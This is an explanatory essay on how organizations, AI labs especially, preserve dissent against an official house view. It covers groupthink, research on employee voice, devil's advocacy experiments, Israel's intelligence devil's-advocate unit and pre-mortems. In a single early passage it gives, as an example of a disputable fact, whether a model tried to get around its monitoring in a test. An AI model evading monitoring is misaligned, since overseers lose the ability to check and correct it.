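# Organizational practices for preserving internal dissent against an AI lab's house view

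## House views, internal dissent and how to judge practices that protect it

Companies that build advanced AI systems repeatedly have to decide how dangerous their work is and whether to continue it. Their leaders eventually settle on a house view, which is the official judgement on risk and strategy that they expect staff to work from. Internal dissent is disagreement with the house view that a member of the organization expresses to colleagues, leaders or overseers. Diplomatic services, nuclear regulators and manufacturers have set up practices meant to preserve such disagreement, so that it does not depend wholly on the courage of individuals, and AI labs have begun to do the same.

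The best-known house view in AI is roughly that powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so it is better for a careful lab to be at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long explained its own existence in about these terms. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that the company wants every investor to know that its product poses existential risks to humanity. An Anthropic employee who says that AI could be catastrophic is therefore repeating the house view. To dissent, the employee would have to claim that the danger is greater than the company officially thinks, or that the company's own work adds to it.

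### What a dissenter can dispute

The frontier argument combines several kinds of claims. Some are factual, such as how many months a lab is ahead of its nearest rival, or whether a model tried to get around its monitoring in a particular test. Others are risk estimates, such as the probability that a model released with certain safeguards contributes to a catastrophe within a year. Another is that the strategy itself is sound. Someone can accept every number in a lab's safety documents and still think that one more company at the frontier speeds up the race it hoped to make safer, or that no private firm has the right to impose even a small chance of disaster on people who never agreed to it.

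Colleagues can usually settle a dispute about facts by rerunning the test or reading the logs. They can't settle a dispute about a risk estimate that way, but they can compare reasons and record forecasts to score later. Disputes about strategy are harder to settle because they depend on values and on what rivals would have done if the lab had stopped, and because the people judging the strategy took their jobs believing it was right. Strategy is also the most awkward subject to raise, since questioning it means telling colleagues that their work may be making things worse, while questioning a test result is ordinary engineering. So a lab can argue constantly about its evaluations but hardly ever about whether it should be building the model, and outsiders who hear about the lively arguments may wrongly conclude that it debates its strategy just as openly.

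### Why people stay silent

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the most famous account of suppressed doubt in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). He studied American foreign-policy failures, above all the Kennedy administration's decision to land a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and argued that close-knit groups under stress come to value agreement over a realistic assessment of the options. Members keep their doubts to themselves and take each other's silence for consent. They pressure anyone who objects, and some appoint themselves "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the leader. Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy adviser who had opposed the landing in writing, later reproached himself for saying so little in the meetings.

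The term "groupthink" has lasted better than Janis's theory of it. Janis chose cases knowing how they had ended and then searched the records for symptoms, which made them easy to find. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed two decades of research in 1993 and found little support for the full model, and experiments did not consistently show that cohesion, the cause Janis stressed most, makes decisions worse. In 1998, Roderick Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs using records that Janis had not had, and argued that Kennedy was weighing political costs at home more than going along with a comfortable group. If Kramer is right, a franker discussion might have changed little, since Kennedy already knew what he wanted and why. The same may be true of a lab whose leaders have heard the objections and have commercial reasons to proceed.

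Researchers on employee voice and silence study when individual employees with something to say tell their bosses. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85 percent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. Many said they feared being seen as troublemakers, damaging a relationship or being punished. Others thought speaking up would make no difference.

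Fear and futility both keep employees silent, but they call for different remedies. An anonymous suggestion box makes speaking up less risky, but it does not help an employee who expects leaders to ignore the suggestion, and leaving suggestions unanswered will confirm that expectation. A manager who visibly acts on criticism makes speaking up seem less futile, but employees who have seen a critic passed over for promotion may still be afraid. Fear and a sense of futility also build up with experience. A review from SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychology, describes speaking up as iterative, in that what happens around an employee after the first attempt affects whether they try again. The same review reports that people speak up more where they share a belief that doing so is acceptable.

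At AI labs, the balance between fear and futility as causes of silence may be unusual. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers with pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars who criticize company strategy online, and whose scarcity gives them enormous leverage over their employers. They probably have little fear of dismissal. A junior policy analyst or a contractor lacks that protection, and the 2026 disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that it has limits even for well-placed staff. Where fear is weak, futility probably accounts for more of the remaining silence.

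### How managers rate people who challenge plans

The fear of speaking up has some basis. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) tested whether managers respond differently to challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, and supportive voice, which defends them. According to the Institute for PR's summary, *Upward Communication*, Burris collected data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors for the first of three studies. People who spoke up supportively received better performance ratings, and people who challenged received worse ones. That result alone proves little, since weak performers might complain more.

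Two experiments examined this problem. In one, 45 MBA students, executive MBA students and working professionals played a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported existing practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less willing to take up the challenger's idea. In the other, 51 teams of four undergraduates played the managers of a small bookstore chain and had to choose a supply strategy for its new music department. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* reports that every member received facts favouring one plan, while one member also received facts which, if the team explored them properly, showed that a different plan was better. That member was told to speak up. The more often a member made challenging statements, the lower the leader tended to rate that member's performance and the less valuable the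 leader found the member's comments.

The study was designed so that the challenger in the bookstore teams was right, but the challenger was still penalized. Burris also introduced half of the informed members in a way that suggested special expertise. Leaders valued the experts' comments more overall, but the penalty for making many challenges did not shrink. This is discouraging for a lab that relies on its specialists to speak out.

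The evidence is limited because the teams were students who met for one exercise, with no shared history and nothing at stake. Real managers also know that many challenges are mistaken. Findings in the wider literature are mixed. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (Burris, Detert and Romney, 2013) notes that earlier research found both benefits and costs for employees who speak up, and tries to reconcile these findings by comparing employees' and managers' accounts of how much the employees had spoken. Researchers are still trying to explain why leaders do not embrace employees who question their decisions. NC State's *Why do leaders like bootlickers* (2025) covers a newer set of studies on this question, the first with 143 MBA students.

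Rank also affects whether a group accepts a correct answer from one of its members. Nextgov also recounts a 1950s experiment with American bomber crews in which one member knew the correct answer to a problem. When that member was the pilot, 94 percent of the group accepted the answer, compared with 80 percent for the navigator and 63 percent for the gunner. In a lab, the person who first notices something odd in a model's behaviour may well have low rank, like the gunner.

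### The case for a shared view

None of this makes a house view a defect. Thousands of people cannot reopen the question of whether their company should exist every Monday. A settled view lets teams plan around the same assumptions, and it lets outsiders hold the company to a position. It also saves time, which has a safety value of its own if a lab must respond quickly to a dangerous flaw. Curi's reporting shows what happens when the shared position weakens. Policymakers in Washington complained that AI companies opposed regulatory proposals at some points and supported them at others, and one source close to the administration held that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. (OpenAI's spokesperson called the internal debate a good thing and attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its own technology.)

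Many technology companies use a norm called "disagree and commit" to get the benefits of both argument and unity. Amazon's written leadership principles require managers to challenge decisions they think are wrong, even when that is uncomfortable, and to commit fully once the company has decided. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote in a shareholder letter published in 2017 that he had followed the norm himself by backing a television project he doubted, because his team believed in it. The norm helps by making it a duty to object and by keeping people who lost the argument from slowly sabotaging the decision.

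"Disagree and commit" works best for decisions with a clear date and a bearable downside. A television series that flops costs money, and everyone learns from it. The view that a lab should stay at the frontier has no clear decision date, and employees who join after the lab has committed to it may never get a stage at which disagreement is welcome. New evidence also keeps arriving. If staff treat commitment as a promise to stop looking at it, the norm produces the silence it was supposed to prevent. To work at an AI lab, the norm would have to specify when the question will be reopened, and perhaps what evidence would reopen it early.

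### Commercial pressure in 2026

Commercial pressure is the influence of revenue, investors, employees' shares and competitors' releases on what an organization decides and what its staff are willing to say. By December 2026 it was very strong at the two labs discussed most below.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The offering raised about $93.5 billion before costs, and seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of stock privately, according to Anthropic (2026). Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the employees' combined holdings at an estimated $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 people. Some very large holdings raise that average, since at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent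 of their stock on the first day and another 35 percent after the company's 2026 earnings, so the value of more than half their stock would still depend on the later share price.

Anthropic's costs are more fixed than its income. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports from the prospectus that revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, with 80 percent coming from customers who pay by usage. Many of these customers have made no long-term commitment and can leave at once if they prefer a rival's newer model. Anthropic's contracts for computing power run for years and can require payment even for capacity it does not use. These commitments total $637 billion, according to Fried, who adds that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year.

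OpenAI has a different problem, which is stalled revenue. Its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and some 20 percent below internal expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The report partly attributed this to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model. Google's Neon model had been taking market share since late November, and Amazon released its first open model in the first week of December. OpenAI had already filed confidentially for a public offering (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*) and plans to list in 2027. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reported a memo in which the company's president, Greg Brockman, made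 "time-discounted revenue" its guiding measure. Time discounting normally values a dollar now above a dollar later, so on such a measure a delay for extra safety testing counts as a loss even if every customer waits for the release.

These figures show a would-be dissenter how much money an objection could put at risk. OpenAI brings in about $4 billion a month, though asking for one more month before a release would put only part of that at risk. At Anthropic, the same request could affect the savings of nearly every colleague. The figures do not show that anyone has kept quiet for money, and wealth can also make dissent easier, because an engineer with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign.

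### Five practices and four tests

Organizations have tried many ways of protecting disagreement under conditions like these. Five have either a body of research behind them or a record of use:

- Devil's advocacy is disagreement voiced by someone with an assignment to argue against the favoured option, whatever they believe, as distinct from the sincere dissent of a person who holds the view.
- In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and each member writes down why.
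- Anonymous polls and internal markets turn staff opinion into numbers, either as survey answers or as the prices at which employees trade bets on an outcome.
- A red team attacks a plan, an argument or a system to find its weaknesses, and at an AI lab the target can be the lab's own case that its models are safe enough.
- A dissent channel is a formal route by which staff can put a disagreement before senior people, who owe them an answer; a noncompliance report, by contrast, alleges that the organization has broken its own rules or the law.

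Several of these practices offer speakers either anonymity or confidentiality. Anonymity means that nobody can learn who spoke, while confidentiality means that somebody knows and promises not to tell. A survey without names may still not be anonymous if it breaks down answers by team and one team has four members, or if only one person could have known a technical detail in a comment. Confidentiality is weaker protection because it depends on the person who holds the name and on what a court or a chief executive can make that person reveal, but it allows follow-up questions and a reply. Anonymity also hides the speaker's rank, which would have helped the gunner in the bomber crew and hurt the pilot, and it hides the speaker's expertise.

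Four tests make it possible to compare practices as different as a betting market and a letter to the board:

1. Does the practice bring out disagreement that would otherwise go unsaid?
2. Does that disagreement reach someone able to act on it?
3. Does it improve decisions, or at least change them?
4. Does the practice last when it is costly?

An organization can check the first by comparing what people write privately with what they say in meetings. The second may matter more than it seems. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) combined interviews across several industries with data from units of credit unions. Units did better when concerns reached a leader with the power to respond, and worse when concerns circulated among co-workers who lacked that power. An internal message board full of worried engineers could therefore pass the first test without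 benefiting the lab.

Whether a practice improves decisions is the hardest thing to measure, because nobody sees what the organization would have decided without it. Leaders who change course seldom record whose objection moved them. The kind of leader who invites criticism may also decide well for other reasons, which makes it hard to tell how much open deliberation contributes to the good foreign policy decisions that Nextgov links to it. Researchers can avoid these problems in the laboratory by using tasks with a known right answer, as Burris did, but such tasks lack the stakes of real decisions. Many studies measure something easier, such as how many objections a group produced or how confident its members felt afterwards.

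Rare disasters make the difficulty worse. Suppose a lab's leaders put the chance that a release leads to catastrophe at 1 percent and a dissenter puts it at 10 percent. The release goes ahead and nothing happens. The leaders gave that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the dissenter gave it 0.90, so the evidence favours the leaders by a ratio of only 1.1. An observer who started with even odds between the two estimates should now give the leaders' estimate a probability of about 52 percent. Reaching odds of twenty to one in the leaders' favour would take about 32 independent, uneventful releases. A lab's clean record is therefore weak evidence against its critics, and equally weak evidence for a researcher who wants to know whether heeding them made the lab safer.

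Durability, the fourth test, is easier to observe, but only when a practice comes under pressure. A practice that ran smoothly while nothing depended on it has not been tested for durability. The best evidence comes from cases where taking a dissenter seriously would have delayed a launch, lost a contract or lowered the share price, and where the leaders who stood to lose could also have shut the practice down.

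## Devil's advocates: experiments with assigned and sincere dissenters

Devil's advocacy takes its name from an office that the Catholic Church created in 1587. When the Church considered someone for sainthood, one official argued for the candidate and another, the devil's advocate, argued against, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional role in 1983 to simplify the process. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had sincerely called her a fraud, and decided that his argument was irrelevant. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In effect, the Church had replaced an assigned dissenter with a sincere one, and Nemeth's experiments are the best-known evidence that the difference matters.

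### The procedure and its relative

In an organization, devil's advocacy usually starts with a plan that somebody has already prepared. One person or subgroup takes on the job of finding weak assumptions and facts that count against the plan, then presents a critique. The advocate does not have to propose a better plan. The planners then answer the critique or revise their plan.

Unlike devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason introduced to corporate planning in 1969, requires a counterproposal. One side sets out the assumptions behind the first plan, the other builds a full rival plan from opposing assumptions, and the group hears both argued before it decides. The management researcher Cosier called this requirement the fundamental difference between the two techniques, and suggested that planners might get the same benefit without it. Writing a second plan is a lot of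 work, but it answers the question "what would you do instead?", which critics of a lab's strategy often hear and a devil's advocate can leave unanswered. In a dialectical inquiry into the view that the lab should stay at the frontier, someone would have to write out, in comparable detail, what the company would do if it stopped training frontier models.

### Assigned critics against unchallenged experts

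Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments mainly compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with the "expert" approach, in which decision makers receive a planning specialist's recommendation and nobody challenges it. Devil's advocacy did better than the expert approach, but the advantage of dialectical inquiry was less clear.

The tasks behind this result were fairly unlike boardroom decisions. Many experiments used a prediction exercise in which people saw several numerical cues, such as a company's financial indicators, and estimated an outcome that depended on them only loosely. After many rounds, researchers scored the estimates for accuracy. Schweiger and Finger (1984) had already warned in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy* that much of the debate rested on this one exercise, and that the order in which people received the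 material might be affecting the results.

Other experiments used a written business case. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, one of Schwenk's own studies, participants received an expert's analysis, a devil's advocate treatment or a dialectical one, on paper or on videotape, and then produced alternative strategies and recommendations for a company. Participants in a study like this read or watch a critique and then write down what the company should do, and they may never argue with anybody.

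Later experiments with live groups point the same way. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* compared groups that met in person with groups that worked through computers. Groups using devil's advocacy considered more solutions to a case problem and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or an expert's advice. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies published since Mason's and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. Field cases rarely have a comparison group, so the experiments deserve more weight on which technique is better. But Fjermestad points out that only the field cases involved actual leaders. Much of the difficulty for a real devil's advocate is dealing with a leader who has already made up their mind.

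Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-advancing middle managers who worked on strategic planning, and found no difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy. Three years earlier, Schweiger and Sandberg had run a similar experiment with James Ragan, using MBA students. Both techniques produced better recommendations than consensus-seeking, but the consensus groups were more satisfied and keener to keep working together. That may affect whether an organization keeps the practice, because people tend to drop meetings they dislike.

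### The same words from a sincere dissenter

All these comparisons were between an assigned critic and either no critic or another formal technique. Nemeth wanted to know how an assigned critic compares with someone who sincerely disagrees. She and three graduate students at Berkeley began the first experiment in 1998 and published it in 2001 as *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*.

Participants sat in fours at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They had to decide how much compensation the victim in a personal injury case should get for pain and suffering, choosing among eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to more than $525,000. Every participant favoured less than $150,000, as the researchers knew from earlier tests they would. The messages that seemed to come from the other three members were preprogrammed. In these messages, two members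 agreed with the participant. The third either agreed, argued for high compensation as a personal opinion, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical in the last two conditions.

Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers sorted these by origin, separating a participant's own ideas from paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and by direction, noting whether they favoured the participant's first position or considered both sides. People who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and gave the two sides balanced attention. People who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts in defence of the position they had started with. Psychologists call this bolstering, and it is nearly the reverse of what an organization wants from a devil's advocate.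 (Nemeth's comparison here is with sincere dissent. It does not establish that an advocate leaves people more entrenched than silence would.)

The advocate may have been unconvincing because nobody knew what the advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with a management problem that groups of four discussed over eight rounds. An accomplice of the experimenters typed the dissenting comments from a script, again with the same wording in every condition. In one condition, the dissenter was a member who disagreed. In the other three, the experimenter had asked the dissenter to act as devil's advocate, and the group knew either that the advocate privately agreed with the majority, that the advocate privately held the view they were arguing, or nothing about the advocate's opinion. Participants then listed as many solutions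 as they could, and the researchers counted them and rated their quality.

The advocate's known opinion made no difference on any measure. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than all three kinds of advocacy, even when the advocate was known to believe the assigned position. That advocate and the sincere dissenter both argued, in the same words, for something they had apparently believed from the start, and their listeners knew it. The only difference was that the advocate had been asked to play a role, and according to Nemeth, that request eliminated the benefit.

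This result suggests that a lab that tries to fix a hollow devil's advocate by giving the role to a real sceptic, such as its best-known internal critic, may teach colleagues to discount what that person says. A manager would have reason to be cautious about relying on the result, though, because failing to find a difference among three kinds of advocate is weaker evidence than finding one, and typing a list of solutions after a computer chat is quite different from making a decision.

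Nemeth's explanation is that listeners treat a role-player differently, because someone acting a part can't be persuaded to change position and needs no courage to object. Listeners also have a good reason to discount an assigned objection, since the advocate would have objected to any plan and the fact that they objected is therefore no evidence about this one. When a competent colleague objects unprompted, the others learn that someone with much the same facts came to a different conclusion.

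In both experiments, the "sincere" dissenter and the devil's advocate followed scripts. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of what listeners believe about a speaker and leave out any difference in how hard the speaker tries, which is probably large. According to Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a management book, devil's advocates have little to gain from challenging the dominant view hard and often let the consensus refute them. If so, Nemeth's scripts made the assigned advocates more forceful than real ones tend to be.

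Nemeth does think one form of assigned criticism comes close to sincere dissent. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff must write a memo against their own decision to buy a stock. They spend several days on the memo and have to defend it under questioning. Like a pre-mortem, the exercise makes people argue against a choice they have already made. Nemeth gives no figures on whether the firm invests better as a result.

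### One-sided searches and losing investments

Nemeth measured what individuals thought after seeing messages on a screen. For *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey studied groups that talked, recruiting 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organizations. They examined groups' habit of looking mainly for information that supports a choice they already favour. In experiments of this kind, a group makes a provisional choice and then selects further material to read, knowing which items support the choice and which oppose it. The search is one-sided if the group mostly requests supporting items.

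The researchers first asked people individually which option they preferred. They then formed three-person groups, some unanimous and some with one dissenter, and had some groups of each type use devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent the one-sided search. Confidence explained an important part of the effect, because groups that are surer of their choice see less reason to read the case against it.

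*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) used the same combination of conditions to study escalation, the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Participants said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. They then joined groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and made a series of decisions with or without a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate.

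Perhaps the formal role gave an existing minority more time to speak, or made its objections seem like a normal part of the meeting. One experiment can't establish either explanation, but it suggests that an organization can use both assigned and sincere dissent, and that an advocate may be most useful where somebody already has doubts. Escalation is also closer than jury awards to the situation of a lab that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power.

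### Hidden profiles

More thoughts and a more balanced reading list do not guarantee a better decision. To test whether decisions improve, researchers need a problem with a right answer that a group can miss. Many have used the hidden profile, in which each member's own information points to the wrong option and the group can identify the right one only by combining everyone's information.

Suppose three managers at a lab must choose between releasing a model now and waiting a month, and that every advantage and drawback counts equally. All three know two advantages of releasing now: customers are asking for the model, and a rival is about to launch. They also know one drawback of waiting, lost revenue. Each manager also knows one flaw in the model and one benefit of waiting, both unknown to the other two.

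| | What each manager knows | What the three know together |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2 advantages, 1 drawback | 2 advantages, 3 drawbacks |
| Wait a month | 1 advantage, 1 drawback | 3 advantages, 1 drawback |

If the managers vote immediately, they will unanimously and wrongly decide to release the model, even though none of them has lied or lacked courage. Each may think the flaw they know about is a small exception to a good case, and never learn about the other two.

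Groups are bad at solving hidden profiles. In the first study, by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but 18 percent did when the problem was a hidden profile. Groups tend to bargain over members' initial preferences before going through the facts. When they do discuss facts, they spend more time on those everybody knows, since more people can bring them up. Members also mostly mention facts that support their own preference.

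Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but groups with conflicting preferences found the best option 12 percent of the time, against 24 percent for groups that agreed. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested this again in a better-controlled experiment, reported in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They analysed 135 groups of three students, who acted as an airline's selection committee and chose among four candidates for a pilot's job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. In hidden-profile groups, each member saw only some of these points: three good and three bad for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

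The researchers asked for individual preferences before the discussion and used them to form the groups. All 19 groups with full information picked the right candidate. Among the hidden-profile groups, 2 of 28 (7 percent) picked the right candidate when all members began with the same wrong preference, 12 of 46 (26 percent) when members disagreed but were all wrong, and 26 of 42 (62 percent) when members disagreed and one of them favoured the right candidate. Groups that disagreed did about equally well whether one member stood against two or all three preferred different candidates.

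Disagreement seems to have worked mainly by making groups talk more. Groups that disagreed discussed the candidates for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up 71 percent of the available information instead of 54 percent. Members of one unanimous group told each other whom they preferred and chose that person without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

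The benefit of having a member who is right is well supported, but the evidence that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong is weaker. With one more success among the unanimous groups, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual threshold. The task also favoured discussion in ways a lab's decisions don't. The researchers told every group that one candidate was clearly best and that members held different information, required a unanimous decision and set no firm time limit.

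This experiment had no devil's advocates, but another hidden-profile study, *Uncovering hidden profiles*, did. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon gave groups a mystery to solve and, in some groups, asked one member to question assumptions and probe the others' reasoning. Roberto (2012) reported that groups with an advocate performed much better than those without. When a reader asked what methods the advocates had used, Roberto replied that the researchers had not observed them. The advocates' job was more to ask questions than to defend an opposing view, and questions may bring out facts that colleagues know but have not shared.

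### How the findings fit together

Schwenk's result and Nemeth's are compatible because the experiments behind them made different comparisons. In the older experiments, groups with a devil's advocate read or heard a critique, while groups that relied on an expert did not. The advocate's groups therefore had more counterarguments, so it is not surprising that they did better. Nemeth held the arguments constant and varied only where they seemed to come from. An assigned advocate can supply missing objections, but colleagues may be less willing to rethink their views than if someone who believed those objections had raised them. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that some of the benefit of devil's advocacy may come from the structure it gives a meeting, with a set time for criticism, rather than from dissent itself.

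Devil's advocacy therefore usually works better than no challenge and usually worse than real disagreement. But an organization cannot order sincere dissent the way it can assign an advocate. If nobody in a meeting doubts the plan, the evidence favours assigning a critic over having none. If somebody does have doubts, appointing someone else to feign dissent may let the group feel it has heard the other side without hearing those doubts.

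The experiments also leave out what makes dissent hard in a company. Most participants were students who met for an hour or two and would not have to work together afterwards. Those in the pilot study received 9 euros each and a chance to win a music voucher. A sincere dissenter in such a study suffers no consequences for speaking up, whereas Burris found that leaders gave lower ratings to people who challenged them, even in a one-off exercise. The best argument for an official devil's advocate is that the role excuses the speaker, who can say that criticizing was the assignment. But these experiments measured how dissent affects listeners once someone has voiced it, not whether the role gets frightened people to voice doubts they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

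### Israel's devil's advocate unit

The longest-running test outside the laboratory is in Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman. Before the war of October 1973, its analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had mobile air defences that would let it retake most of Sinai, and they discounted reports that did not fit. After the war, Aman set up a small department to dispute its assessments, often called Ipcha Mistabra, roughly "the opposite appears to be true" in Aramaic. The department's head reports to the chief of military intelligence, not to the head of the research division, whose conclusions the department challenges.

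INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 book on the department, describes five decades of ups and downs. David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, who wrote the book with access to internal documents, found that the department's work wears down the relationships it depends on. Analysts resent reviewers whose job is to unsettle them. The reviewers may then lose touch with the discussions that shape assessments and miss details, which gives analysts a fair reason to dismiss their critiques. The department was most effective when the chief of military intelligence trusted its head. Attempts to set up something similar in the Mossad and the Shin Bet, Israel's other two main intelligence services, had little success.

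The book judges the department by whether it makes analysts compete to explain events, rather than by whether its assessments prove right. This is somewhat reasonable, because a unit that must always argue the contrary will usually be wrong. In 2008 the department's head reportedly said that the contrary assessment had held up in few cases. But this standard makes it very hard to show that the department is failing, and a poor record of predictions gives commanders a reason to ignore its next assessment.

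Decision-makers have ignored at least one devil's advocate who was correct. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The crew had not activated the ship's anti-missile system because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*, the devil's advocate had argued from earlier reports that Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles.

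The case people cite most now is the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a report by the Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 that, four times in the preceding weeks, the department's head had challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the Palestinian Authority was recovering. The officer sent this argument to senior military and political decision makers in written notes on September 21 and 26, and repeated it at an annual strategy session on September 26 and at a debate before the chief of military intelligence the next day.

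This account comes from a letter the officer wrote on December 3, 2023, after the disaster, when everyone in Israeli intelligence had reason to show that they had seen it coming. The notes' dates and wide distribution make it more credible than memory alone. Even if the account is accurate, the warning gave no date, place or method. It was a reason to raise the alert on the Gaza border, but commanders could not have known from it to expect a mass invasion of nearby towns.

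Bar (2024), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, suggests in *7 October* why the warnings had so little effect: the department had lost officers, its commander held a lower rank than before, and by October 2023 it was no longer relevant. Bar also says that few, if any, senior intelligence officers challenged the prevailing assumptions about Hamas on the eve of the attack. That is hard to reconcile with the officer's letter, unless the department had lost so much standing that its head no longer counted as a senior officer.

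A sincere dissenter had no more success. Israeli intelligence had intercepted Hamas's plan of attack in early 2022, and Bar describes how the sergeant major who translated it, a 25-year-old woman with expertise on Hamas, worked out which signs would show that Hamas was about to carry it out. She repeatedly asked to discuss the plan, but her superiors refused. On September 28 they finally agreed to discuss her findings after the holidays, but Hamas attacked first. Her superiors were able to put off hearing her, whereas Nemeth's participants had to read what the dissenter wrote.

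The department shows that an organization can keep an official dissenter for fifty years while letting the position lose its influence. Its survival is weak evidence that it improves decisions, and the same caution applies to other agencies. *Analytical Tradecraft* (Marchio, 2023) recounts a largely unknown American effort to create a devil's advocacy programme after the 1973 war. Dutch military intelligence has a devil's advocate today. Claver, who holds the job, gives an insider's assessment in *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence*, describing the system as an enduring source of learning and trust.

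### Devil's advocates at AI labs

No AI lab appears to have reported assigning devil's advocates in the strict sense. The closest documented practice is at Anthropic, where an internal team reviews and challenges the company's safety case. If Nemeth is right about how listeners treat role-players, people will take such a team's objections more seriously when its members are also free to say an argument is sound.

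## Pre-mortems: what the studies measured

A devil's advocate attacks a plan while colleagues listen or defend it. In a pre-mortem everybody attacks it, including the person who wrote it, because the leader has told them to assume that it has already failed. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise as the opposite of a medical post-mortem, which teaches doctors something but comes too late for the patient. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, set out the steps for readers of the *Harvard Business Review*:

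1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Working alone for a few minutes, each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep back as impolite.
4. The project manager reads out one reason, then each of the others reads out a different one, and they continue until the team has recorded them all.
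5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

### Why assuming failure might free people to speak

In an ordinary risk review, anyone who says what might go wrong casts doubt on a plan that colleagues want to believe in. McKinsey Quarterly notes that a team is usually most harmonious at the start of a project, so raising problems then can seem disloyal, and people often hold back even when the leader asks for honest criticism. In a pre-mortem, the leader tells the team to assume the project has failed. Finding faults then becomes the task, and people look unhelpful if they list none.

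Writing first and taking turns may also help with hidden profiles, where groups keep discussing facts everybody knows. Each person commits to a list before hearing anyone else's, and then has to contribute something new. In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing to give military planners some advanced software. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

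Klein chose that example because it went well. The procedure also leaves some of the usual risks in place, since people read their reasons aloud under their own names, and a nervous junior employee can write down only the safe ones. Participants may also discount each other's reasons, because listeners in Nemeth's experiments discounted objections that someone had been asked to make, and in a pre-mortem the leader asks everyone to make them. But participants think up their own reasons, which may persuade them more than hearing somebody else's. None of the pre-mortem experiments described below tested this.

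### The 30 percent figure

Klein's article cites one paper, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. They studied prospective hindsight, imagining that a future event has already happened and explaining why. According to Klein, they found that it improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 percent. Consultants and trainers have repeated the number since.

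Collins explains in *The premortem* that the researchers varied whether people treated an event as certain to have happened or as something that might happen, then counted the reasons people gave for it. Those who treated the event as certain gave about 30 percent more reasons. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

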